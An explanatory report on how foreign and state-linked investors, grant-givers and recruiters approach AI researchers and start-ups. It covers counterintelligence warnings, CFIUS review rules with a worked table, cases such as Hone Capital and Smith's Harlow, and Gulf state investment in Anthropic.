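# Foreign investors, state-linked actors and AI researchers

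## How foreign money reaches AI researchers, and why states take an interest

Building advanced AI takes a lot of money and expertise that few people have. AI companies and universities look abroad for both, and foreign investors, funders and employers also seek them out. Most of the resulting offers are ordinary business. Some come from state-linked actors, meaning people, companies, funds or institutes that a government owns, directs, finances or can compel. Security agencies in several countries believe that some of these actors want the technology more than a financial return.

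Michael Casey, then the head of US counterintelligence, described the typical approach in Marketplace's *U.S. startups should be wary of knowledge theft disguised as investment* (2024). An investor talks of investing a large sum in a start-up that badly needs cash, but asks to see its intellectual property first, to be sure the investment is sound. The investor then disappears with the intellectual property and sets up a competing business in another country. Casey named no company, and he was talking about start-ups in general, not only those that work on AI.

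### The routes

Casey had in mind investors who buy a stake in a start-up. Before the deal, the investor carries out due diligence, the checks during which a company may show confidential data, so it can obtain technical information before investing any money. The investor may also conceal its involvement by becoming a limited partner, someone who puts money into a fund without managing it and whose name is often not public. *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024), from Casey's office, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), describes these tactics for founders. It also lists structuring a deal to avoid review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can change or block foreign stakes on security grounds.

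Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, need sums that few private investors can supply but that sovereign wealth funds, the investment funds that states own, can. A fund with a small share of a very large company may see less of the technology than the main backer of a ten-person start-up does. In such deals, people worry more often about the fund's influence, because the company may feel obliged to accommodate a shareholder it cannot easily replace.

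The funder of a research grant chooses the subject, pays a university group to work on it and receives the results, so it may not need to steal anything. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that more than 100 UK academics had contributed to projects on AI and other subjects that received money from a single Chinese institute. According to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), MI5 linked the institute to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and security service. China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

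Hiring someone is the most direct way to acquire what they know. The job may be a normal post at a foreign company, a place in a talent programme (a government scheme that pays researchers to move to a country or work for it part-time), or a sham. The FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a June 2026 bulletin from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, describes how Chinese military intelligence recruits through online job sites. By its account, officers pose as recruiters or consultants for a cover company with no apparent connection to China. They advertise for analysts, rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information and ask for a trial report on a harmless topic. The "client" then asks for more privileged information, and the conversation moves to an encrypted app. Recruits are paid from a few hundred to several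 thousand dollars a report, often from a stranger's account. The bulletin concerns defence and foreign policy far more than AI, although academics are among the targets. China's London embassy called this warning "entirely fabricated" too.

A proposed collaboration need not involve money. Two groups agree to write a paper together, share a dataset or exchange visitors, and each learns how the other works.

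An approach by any of these routes can be lawful, even when a foreign government values it for what its country gains. According to CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*, FBI officials told reporters in 2023 that foreign commercial investment is one of the legal ways AI knowledge leaves the United States. They also said that other states were recruiting American talent by "lucrative as well as diverse means".

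### What a researcher has that a state may want

According to The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*, an FBI official at the same briefing said foreign actors were after algorithms, data expertise, computing infrastructure and people. For someone at a frontier AI company, sorting these by how they can pass to someone else is more useful.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without having paid to train it. Copying them requires access to the company's computers, so the likely culprit is an insider or a hacker. Investors and grant-givers ordinarily have no reason to have that access. A copy also captures only one version of the model, and someone who has it doesn't learn from it how to train the next one.

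Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. Some are in code and internal documents, but researchers carry many of them in their heads. A method that took a team months of failed experiments to find may take an hour to explain, so a researcher can reveal it in a due diligence meeting, a job interview or a long dinner at a conference. The law protects such methods as trade secrets if they are valuable and their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company seeking investment may lose that protection if it shows its methods to every interested visitor without a confidentiality agreement.

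Practical know-how is harder to write down. It includes knowing which promising ideas do not work and how to tell early that an expensive training run is going wrong. People mostly learn it by working alongside someone who has it, so it spreads through hiring, part-time posts and joint projects. Much of it is general professional skill that an employee may lawfully take to the next job. This helps explain why the FBI official described talent as "one of the most desirable aspects in the AI supply chain".

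Researchers also have contacts. They know who works on what and which colleagues are thinking of leaving, and this knowledge is valuable even if they hold no secrets. The Five Eyes bulletin lists academics, journalists and think-tank staff as at risk because they have indirect or peripheral access to government information, and it describes recruiters who question applicants about the officials they know.

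How far any of this would speed up a rival depends a good deal on the chips and the staff the rival already has.

### AI as a matter of power

Governments would take an interest in any large new industry, but AI stands out because the leaders of the two strongest AI powers openly describe it as a contest between states.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which commits his administration to a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It orders the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies to offer willing AI companies help with security, including threat intelligence and staff vetting. It also instructs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise "the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American security or competitiveness.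 American intelligence officers therefore also have instructions to find out what foreign AI developers are doing, though the memorandum does not order them to steal trade secrets.

China's leaders take a similar view of what is at stake but object to how Washington acts on it. In *习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, 张, 孙 and 龚 (2026) repeated a statement President Xi Jinping first made in 2018, that AI is a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). 青原 (2026) went further in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, a November essay in the Communist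 Party's theory journal, Qiushi, writing that AI is reshaping the international balance of power. The essay accused "certain countries" of treating everything about AI as a security matter and splitting the global industry with export controls.

The American and Chinese positions reinforce each other. American officials tighten controls because they see China as a competitor that wants to catch up by any available means. To Chinese officials, the controls look like an attempt to hold their country down, which strengthens the case for acquiring foreign technology while that is still possible. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Winton and Jarvie (2026), in *China's spy network in the Golden State*, that China aims to speed up its own development, depend less on foreign suppliers and lead in fields such as AI. He considers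 Silicon Valley especially important because it gives access to innovations "at their earliest stages". That would make a small start-up or a university group as interesting as a famous company.

AI companies have begun to hire people for counterintelligence work. Anthropic hired nine in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Some of the increase may only reflect growth across the whole company.

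### Degrees of state link

"State-linked" covers very different relationships, and a great deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

A private investor has the weakest link to a state when it is only subject to that state's laws. The government doesn't own the firm or tell it what to buy, but the law may oblige the firm to hand over data or assist the authorities if they ask, which they may never do. NCSC advises start-ups to check for such laws before they negotiate.

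The link is stronger where a government steers or finances a private firm. NCSC cites a 2018 warning from the US Trade Representative that the Chinese government directs Chinese companies to invest in and buy American ones to obtain technology. This is an American claim about general policy and does not establish whether officials were involved in any particular deal.

A state-owned fund is clearly linked to its government, but ownership alone doesn't establish why the fund invests. A sovereign wealth fund may want a good return for the national treasury, AI services and data centres at home, or a say in the company's decisions, and it may well want several of these.

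Intelligence fronts are at the far end. They look like funders, consultancies or institutes, but exist to serve a spy agency. MI5 places the Chinese institute in this category, saying that the "primary purpose" of the institute's grants is to improve the MSS's technical capability for espionage. But it said many of the academics who took the money would have acted in good faith, without knowing of the institute's connection to the MSS.

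Outsiders often cannot tell which of these they are dealing with. An investor can route money through a fund in a third country, or through a shell company in a place with weak disclosure rules. NCSC lists both among its warning signs, but adds that some of these are also "routine legal tactics". Many honest investors use offshore companies for tax reasons, and some limited partners really are passive.

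### Why most of it is ordinary

The agencies that issue the warnings do not regard foreign money as a problem in itself. NCSC's bulletin opens by calling it "vital funding" for American technology start-ups. In a July 2022 speech about the threat from the Chinese Communist Party, the head of MI5 said that the aim was not to cut Britain off from China, and that having almost 150,000 Chinese students in the country was in almost all cases good for them and for Britain. Investors who ask hard technical questions are usually trying to avoid losing money, and foreign universities usually offer well-paid posts because they want good professors.

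According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), defence contractors and universities with security clearances sent the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal 2025. The agency identified roughly 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities were seeking sensitive information or technology. If all the incidents came from those reports, about one report in eight involved such an attempt. The figures are not specific to AI, and the agency will have missed some real attempts, but they suggest that suspicions about foreign contacts are wrong more often than right, even among people trained in what to look for.

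Research security, the work of protecting research from theft, misuse and undisclosed foreign influence, therefore means sorting a few bad approaches from many good ones. A careless company can lose its methods, but an overzealous government can ruin a scientist who did nothing wrong.

### From warning to conviction

Public claims about state-linked approaches differ greatly in how much stands behind them. In rising order of strength:

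- A warning is a statement by a security agency about a kind of threat. The agency has usually seen evidence that it does not publish, so readers must take its word. The Five Eyes bulletin on fake recruiters is a warning.
- A press report rests on what journalists could find out, often from people who will not give their names. An engineer in Google's AI division told The New York Times that a woman approached him at a New York gym, in a way that "felt off", and that he later heard she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account. That makes the encounter more credible, but whom she worked for remains somebody's judgement.
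- An allegation is an accusation against an identified person or organisation, made outside a criminal court. MI5's alert about the Chinese institute contains one. Another came on 5 November 2026, when three committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives described Alice Huang, an executive at the company Megaspeed, as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. Their wording leans on the press for its support. China's Foreign Ministry called the claim "purely unsubstantiated".
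- A charge commits prosecutors to a specific crime that they must prove, and the accused can answer it. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and former OpenAI engineer, is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for any foreign government, so the case as it stands contains no charge of a state link.
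- A conviction means that a court has found the crime proved, or that the accused has admitted it. On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage.

US law defines economic espionage as stealing trade secrets with the intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. A conviction does not require proof that any government asked for the material or received it. AI-related convictions are also very new. The FBI official who briefed reporters in 2023 said the bureau had not yet brought an AI-related case to court, and another FBI official later called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

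## Investors who ask for technical data

Most public claims that foreign investors want a start-up's technology more than a return are warnings or press reports. The fullest is NCSC's July 2024 bulletin for founders. Tarabay and Capaccio reported in *U.S. warns small tech startups, VC firms* (2024) that NCSC had prepared it with an economic security unit under the Director of National Intelligence and the criminal investigators of the US Air Force and Navy. The bulletin describes several tactics, which one investor could combine, and gives four examples, only one of which names a company.

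### Hiding who is investing

Suppose a city government in China wants a stake in a Californian start-up without attracting attention. It puts money into a Cayman Islands fund, that fund becomes a limited partner in a Delaware venture fund, and the Delaware fund buys the shares. The start-up's shareholder list shows only the Delaware fund, whose managers may have promised their investors confidentiality.

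What the city learns depends on its agreement with the fund. A passive limited partner gets reports on how its investment is performing. The fund's managers usually know much more about the companies they back, sometimes including technical plans. A large limited partner may have negotiated the right to see some of this information, or may ask for it anyway.

The Financial Times found that Chinese investors who put money into Silicon Valley in the 2010s often gave their American funds Western-sounding names, although they had raised the money partly from national and local governments and state-owned companies. El Cronista published the report in Spanish as *Un multimillonario chino, secretos industriales y el FBI*. Using a misleading name is less serious than theft, however, and founders who had asked where the money came from might have got an honest answer.

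NCSC names only one investor, IDG Capital, a venture capital and private equity firm that has invested in more than 1,600 companies. NCSC's evidence is that the US Department of Defense added IDG to its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024. NCSC does not accuse IDG in the bulletin of disguising its ownership or taking anyone's data.

IDG immediately denied the military link. "We are not a Chinese military company," a spokeswoman said in Bloomberg Law's *IDG Capital Works to Rebut US Claims Over China Military Ties* (2024). The firm complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand, according to the South China Morning Post's *IDG Capital works to rebut US 'confusion' over its inclusion*, which added that the list carries no sanctions or other direct penalties. The Pentagon took IDG off the list in December 2024, five months after NCSC's bulletin. The Federal Register's *Notice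 of Removal of Designated Chinese Military Companies* (2024) gives only "current information" as the basis for the decision. IDG welcomed the removal as an "important correction and clarification" in Bloomberg Law's *IDG Capital Dropped From Pentagon's China List* (2024).

*Removal from US blacklist shows that suppression moves lack legitimacy* (Cheng, 2024), an article in the state-run China Daily, presented the removal of IDG and a chip-equipment maker as evidence that Washington was using political means to hold back global competitors. The article drew on company executives and industry experts and was not an official response to the bulletin. But the US government had itself withdrawn the listing that NCSC relied on, so IDG is now a poor example of the danger.

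### Data first, then no deal

The approach Michael Casey described can look like an ordinary funding round until the investor disappears. In any round, an investor looks at a company's finances and product, then asks harder questions as the parties get closer to signing. At an AI start-up, these might concern how the team trained its model, which data it used and what the model costs to run. A dishonest investor goes through the same stages but asks for more at each one, perhaps sending an engineer to a technical call or requesting access to the code.

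NCSC says some American and European firms have alleged that investors based in China obtained their data in this way and then withdrew their offers. It doesn't name the firms or say how many there were. Honest investors also withdraw when due diligence gives them reasons not to invest, so a withdrawn offer is weak evidence of theft unless something else comes to light, such as a rival product built on the same unpublished method.

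The bulletin's British example appears to be Smith's Harlow, a precision engineering company, and if so it is better documented. NCSC describes an unnamed firm that agreed to a takeover by a Chinese investor and began handing over technology in return for part of the price. The investor then abandoned the takeover, and the firm faced bankruptcy. The head of MI5 described a closely matching case in his July 2022 speech. Smith's Harlow made a deal in 2017 with a Chinese firm called Futures Aerospace, which paid £3 million for quality control procedures and training courses, the first of three agreed transfers. Futures dropped the deal after Smith's Harlow had shared more of its intellectual property. The British company, whose chairman said the buyers had "taken what they wanted", went into administration in 2020.

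MI5's account identifies the seller, the buyer and the sum, and includes a complaint from someone who was there, but it doesn't give Futures' version or say what else might have contributed to the failure. MI5 did not allege that Futures stole anything. Smith's Harlow transferred the technology under a contract, before the sale that was supposed to make the transfer worthwhile had gone through. The case is about engineering, but an AI start-up could make the same mistake by handing over its training code in instalments.

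NCSC advises founders to decide, before negotiations start, what they will and will not share, and to make sure their contracts are enforceable in the investor's own country. An AI company can often let an investor test a model over the internet, on the investor's own examples, without handing over the weights or explaining the training method. An investor who needs to know more could agree to have an independent expert inspect the code and report only a verdict.

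### Paying the staff

An investor who cannot get technology from the company may try its employees. NCSC cites the chief executive of an American start-up who told Congress in 2023 that some Chinese venture capital firms may target and pay start-up employees to obtain technology, and then fund competitors in China. The payment might look like a consulting fee or seed money for the employee's own company.

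This is the most serious accusation in the bulletin and the one with the least evidence. NCSC names neither the executive nor the venture firms. The executive was suing defendants in China for trade-secret theft at the time, and so had first-hand experience but also a stake in the matter. Employees can in any case seek investors themselves, as Linwei Ding did when he tried to raise Chinese funding for a start-up while still working at Google.

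### Pitch competitions

Start-up founders also describe their technology to strangers at pitch competitions, where they compete for prizes and investment. In September 2025 NCSC and its partners, now including Canada's security intelligence service, published *Safeguarding Western Tech Startups*, a bulletin about contests run by bodies affiliated with the Chinese government or Communist Party.

To enter a pitch competition, a founder may have to submit details of patents, finances and marketing strategy, as well as personal data and photographs. Finalists win a trip to China to compete for cash, subsidies and investment. The larger prizes may depend on forming a company there. NCSC says foreign firms in China often face state-sponsored efforts to acquire their technology or staff. In 2024 one Chinese city government held competitions in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere.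 It accepted only pitches in one of seven technologies from its industrial policy, and it pressed winners to set up a business in the city and supply bank and passport details.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a major organiser of pitch competitions, describes itself as a "bridge" linking the Communist Party and the government with the country's scientists. Its annual competition has received more than 7,400 pitches since 2016, including 2,032 from 50 countries in 2024. The organisers are fairly open about their aims. The host of a 2023 online contest in Atlanta wrote on a Chinese website that the contest would "attract overseas talent" to China.

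That aim is lawful, and other governments have similar ones. Chile, for example, has paid foreign founders to move to Santiago since 2010. NCSC bases its case on the Chinese state's involvement and the amount of information that entrants give away. It names no start-up that lost its technology through a contest, and its examples are mostly from semiconductors, biomedicine and manufacturing. The US Air Force's investigators, who helped write the bulletin, mention AI in an announcement. In *New bulletin warns startups of foreign threats, AFOSI says* (2025), Brading wrote that technologies "from artificial intelligence to propulsion systems" are especially at risk.

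The contests can harm inventors even if no one intends it, because an inventor who describes an invention in public before applying for a patent may lose the right to one. American law allows a one-year grace period, but many countries are stricter. *AFOSI, NCSC, partners alert academia to foreign threats* (Brading, 2025) reports that the same agencies had made this point in an August 2025 bulletin for universities. The agencies also warned that students remain targets after they leave to found companies, when they tend to be approached through investments and partnerships.

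The most detailed account from a contestant appeared in an October 2025 Times of London report, which was mainly about suspected spies who use personal relationships. Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* summarises it. The unnamed head of a Silicon Valley biotech company entered a Chinese innovation competition with events in Boston, London and Tokyo. He said the organisers had him wear a microphone while government representatives watched from the back of the room. His company won $50,000, which the organisers paid into his personal account. Shortly afterwards, US authorities froze his federal funding and he had to dissolve the company.

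He did not claim that anyone copied his technology. He said the American government's decision ruined the company, and he only suspected the reason: "we revealed we had Asian investors". His suspicion is plausible, because the agencies that fund research at small companies must screen applicants for security risks, and NCSC warned in 2024 that a start-up could lose government funding if a foreign threat actor gained a foothold in it. But he is anonymous, and nobody has publicly explained the decision.

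James Mulvenon, an analyst who advises American companies on risks in China, told The Times that some Chinese investors deliberately make start-ups lose their Pentagon funding by buying enough shares to push foreign ownership over the limit for receiving it. He calls this "drafting". The same report mentions a Senate committee's finding that six of the 25 largest recipients in a federal small-business research programme had "clear ties to China" and still got nearly $180 million from the Pentagon in 2023 and 2024.

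### What CFIUS can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury, is the main legal check on foreign stakes. Until 2018 it could review only deals that might give a foreign investor control of an American business. That year Congress extended its powers to some minority stakes, largely because of Chinese venture capital in Silicon Valley.

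Control of any American business still falls within its jurisdiction, whatever the business makes. Control can arise well below 50% of the shares if the investor can decide or veto important matters. For stakes without control, the company has to be of a sensitive kind. It must develop critical technologies (roughly, those on US export-control lists), operate certain critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data, usually on more than a million people. CFIUS can then review the investment if it brings the investor any one of these:

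- access to non-public technical information, meaning know-how that someone would need to design, make or test a critical technology, or details of how critical infrastructure works (accounts and sales forecasts do not count);
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to either;
- a part in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

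The rules set no minimum percentage. A 1% stake with an observer's seat can qualify.

The rules on minority investments make an exception for foreign limited partners, because American venture funds raise a lot of money abroad. A foreign partner's indirect stake is exempt if an American general partner runs the fund and the foreign partner cannot control the fund's decisions, cannot dismiss the general partner on its own, and gets none of the listed rights or information. The foreign partner may sit on the fund's advisory committee, provided that the committee does not control investment decisions.

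Filing is mostly voluntary, and parties do it because clearance normally protects the deal from being reopened. They must file, at least 30 days before closing, in two situations. The first is when sending the company's critical technology to the investor would require an export licence, and the investor is getting control or one of the listed rights. The second is when an investor buys at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive company and a foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor. If the investor is a fund with a general partner, only the government's share in that partner counts towards the 49%, so a fund can raise most of its money from a foreign state's agencies without meeting this test.

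If nobody files a deal with CFIUS, the committee can still ask about it later and make the investor sell, as it reportedly did with a Saudi-backed fund's stake in the AI chip start-up Rain AI. The president can also order a sale. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) cites an order requiring the Chinese company Suirui to divest Jupiter Systems, and the Justice Department went to court to enforce that order.

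CFIUS has no transaction to review when a would-be investor collects a start-up's files during due diligence and then walks away. The company has to rely on its confidentiality agreement and trade-secret law. It may also have broken the law, since sending export-controlled technology to a foreign investor without a licence is an offence whether or not the investment goes ahead.

### The same 5% on different terms

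The table uses an invented start-up that trains models to steer drones. Some of its software is on an export-control list, and the company would need a licence to send it to China. A privately owned Chinese fund offers $2 million for 5% of the shares. The first three rows vary only the investor's rights. The other rows change the company or the route.

| What the Chinese investor gets | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
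|---|---|---|
| 5%, votes at shareholder meetings, yearly accounts | No | No |
| 5% and an observer's seat on the board | Yes | Yes |
| 5% and a monthly technical briefing, but no seat | Yes | Yes |
| 5% and an observer's seat in a company with no controlled technology but health data on two million people | Yes | No |
| 5% and an observer's seat in a video-editing start-up with no controlled technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data | No | No |
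| A passive share in an American-run fund that buys 5% of the drone company | No | No |

If the drone company grants the observer's seat without filing, the penalty can be more than the investor paid, up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

The video-editing company is probably closer to the typical AI start-up than the drone company. Much commercial AI software is not on any export-control list, so a Chinese fund can take a minority stake, sit in on board meetings and hear about unpublished methods without giving CFIUS any power to intervene. The rules also depend on people telling the truth about access. If a partner at the fund is friendly with the chief technology officer and calls every month, those calls may amount to technical access even though no contract provides for them, but CFIUS would probably never hear of them.

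### Rule changes since late 2024

A Treasury rule of November 2024 made CFIUS better at finding and policing deals. According to Dechert, CFIUS can now demand the information it needs to decide whether it has jurisdiction over a deal that nobody reported. It can also give the parties as little as three business days to respond to proposed conditions for approval.

In its America First Investment Policy of February 2025, the Trump administration promised closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and a fast track for investors from allied countries who limit their ties to "foreign adversaries". Sidley's *US Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a Fast-Track CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) lists these adversaries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela.

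The fast track became the Known Investor Program, which the Treasury began testing in mid-2025 with foreign investors who file often. They answer a long questionnaire in advance, so CFIUS already knows them when a deal comes up. In its February 2026 request for comments in the Federal Register, the Treasury calls checking an investor's "distance and independence from foreign adversaries" a central part of the programme. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) points out that taking part does not exempt investors from filing or guarantee a particular outcome.

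In 2026 CFIUS also added an online form for consulting its staff before filing and, reportedly, an internal clock to speed up decisions. Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026) stresses that none of these steps changes which deals the committee can review or how it judges them. The thresholds in the table are therefore unaffected. (A rule that the Treasury proposed in October 2026, covered in ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), deals with American money going into China and other "countries of concern", not with foreign money coming in.)

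A US-China Board of Investment, which Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up, could matter more to Chinese funds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was meant to identify non-sensitive areas for Chinese investment in advance and "make sure that these investments don't get referred to CFIUS". US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said soon afterwards that the American position on Chinese investment "has not materially changed". By July, Debevoise still considered the board's scope unclear. Even if the board works as Bessent described, it is unlikely to classify advanced AI as non-sensitive.

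### Chinese venture capital in American AI start-ups

Chinese funds were backing American AI companies long before the current boom. The Star's *China's penetration of Silicon Valley creates risks for startups* (2018) described Danhua Capital, a firm based just outside Stanford University that had invested in start-ups working on AI, drones and cybersecurity. The Chinese government had helped to set up and fund the firm.

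Hone Capital was far more active. The Chinese private equity firm CSC Group founded it in California in 2015. CSC's owner, Shan Xiangshuang, is a Communist Party member and former official who had spoken of bringing advanced foreign technology into China faster. In 2016 CSC committed $400 million to a fund with AngelList, an online platform for start-up investment. The arrangement gave Hone first refusal on thousands of deals. By 2017 Hone had put $215 million into about 360 companies, an average of about $600,000 each.

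The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that the FBI was looking into whether Hone had passed trade secrets to the Chinese government, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Reportedly Investigating Hone Capital's Connections to China*. Agents' interviews had focused on companies with federal contracts, mainly in drugs and biotechnology. CSC and Shan's lawyers called the allegations "completely unfounded" and blamed anti-Chinese sentiment and former executives who were in litigation with the group. The FBI would not comment. An investigation is not a charge, and people familiar with Hone's operations told the newspaper that it had no access to confidential information at many of the companies it backed. Hone had several hundred small stakes and could hardly have followed them all closely.

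More investment came with the boom in generative AI. Around 2023, The Information's *American AI Startups Quietly Raise Money From Top Chinese VC Firms* found that Sequoia Capital China, then the largest venture firm in mainland China by assets, had invested in Opus Clip, which cuts long videos into short ones, and in UTA, a travel-planning chatbot. ZhenFund, Source Code Capital, Capital Today and MiraclePlus had also backed American AI start-ups. The article relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the deals, which the parties had not announced. A companion newsletter from The Information counted about ten newly discovered deals, including one with the video company HeyGen, and suggested there were probably many more.

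The state link in these deals is indirect, because the investors are private firms that get some of their money from public bodies. The Wire China, citing PitchBook data, reported that ZhenFund has had 31 limited partners in China. Most of the best-known are companies, such as Tencent, but others are local economic development agencies, such as Chengdu High-tech Investment. An investment from ZhenFund may contain some Chinese local government money, but a founder can infer little from that about whether any official would see the start-up's plans. Critics worry more that Beijing could pressure a private fund to share what it has learned. The Information's newsletter said it was unclear what sensitive information a minority investor could pass on.

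The founders kept quiet about these deals, so their reasons must partly be inferred, but there is a reasonable case for taking the money. Most start-ups struggle to raise funds, and one that turns down a willing investor may not get another. Several of the companies sell consumer tools that a competitor can study by opening an account. Many of the founders are Chinese nationals, and a Beijing fund may be the investor that already knows them. A Chinese investor can also help a founder build relationships in China, as Hone did for the head of Boom, a maker of supersonic aircraft. Respected American investors often joined the same rounds. Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz backed GAlpha, a financial research start-up on The Information's list, alongside its Chinese investors.

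This case is strongest for a small stake without a board seat in a company that has no secrets worth stealing and no plans to sell to the government, and it weakens as the company grows. The FBI questioned Boom's executives about whether information had reached China, although Hone had invested only about $10 million, for less than 1% of the company. A person close to Boom was confident that no technical or financial information had been passed on. Veronica Wu, who ran Hone at the time, had told founders in 2017 not to take Chinese money before they understood how it worked, because Chinese investors often wanted a large share of the company and a board seat.

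## Gulf state funds and American AI companies

The Chinese funds that backed American AI start-ups mostly kept quiet about it, but Gulf governments usually announce their deals. They also invest much larger sums in much larger companies, which have very large bills to pay. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases when it filed to go public.

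A few organizations supply most of the Gulf money. Abu Dhabi, the richest of the United Arab Emirates, launched the investment firm MGX in 2024 with its sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. The Abu Dhabi Media Office names Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan as MGX's chairman. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so MGX is harder to see as a purely financial investor than most state funds are. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a more conventional sovereign wealth fund, manages more than $580 billion. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns the AI company Humain, and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, has a venture capital fund called Prosperity7.

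MGX invests outside investors' money as well as Abu Dhabi's. Its first fund raised $49 billion from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*.

### The Saudi refusal and the FTX shares

Anthropic's first known decision about Gulf money concerned the sale of shares held by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021 and went bankrupt the next year, leaving administrators to sell its 8% stake and repay customers. In March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. The Block noted that one of CNBC's unnamed sources said executives had cited national security. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's founders were not running the sale but had the right to reject buyers.

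The objection to Saudi Arabia did not extend to Abu Dhabi. FTX's administrators sold about two-thirds of their Anthropic stake that month for $884 million, and the largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which BTW Media described as aligned with Mubadala. It paid nearly $500 million for shares that work out to about 3% of Anthropic. Twenty other investors took part in the deal, according to crypto.news' *FTX to sell $884m Anthropic stake to Abu Dhabi firm*. The shares reportedly carried no voting rights, and Anthropic received none of the money.

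The purchase has been very profitable. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, bought $50 million of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 and now puts their value at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. By the same valuation, ATIC's shares would be worth almost $30 billion if it has kept them all.

### Amodei's memo

On 20 July 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Wired obtained the message, and other outlets quoted from it.

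*Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Amodei saw a "truly giant amount of capital" in the Middle East, "easily $100B or more", and thought that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He admitted that the deals would enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it", but he considered "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* also quotes this remark. As a safeguard, he wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" (The American Bazaar), which would leave Anthropic in charge of its own decisions.

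Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf investment an "ethical reversal". That is fair in one respect, since Anthropic was now asking Gulf governments for new money, whereas in 2024 it had let Abu Dhabi buy existing shares from a bankrupt company. But Amodei had earlier argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and he could still believe that if Gulf shareholders got a share of the profits and no say over the technology. His case for seeking the investment therefore depends on whether Anthropic needed the capital and whether investors can hold a financial stake without gaining influence over the technology.

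### Did Anthropic need the money?

In September 2025, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Zawya reported that QIA invested again in the $30 billion round of February 2026 and the $65 billion round of May 2026. Abu Dhabi's MGX joined both 2026 rounds and co-led the February one.

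The known amounts are small relative to the totals. Shortly before the February round closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) put MGX's likely contribution at "hundreds of millions of dollars". Even $900 million would have been 3% of the round. American investment firms led the May round, and Anthropic could probably have filled all three rounds without Gulf money, perhaps at a somewhat lower price.

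Anthropic has also spent little of what it raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That is more than Amodei's minimum estimate of the capital available in the Middle East.

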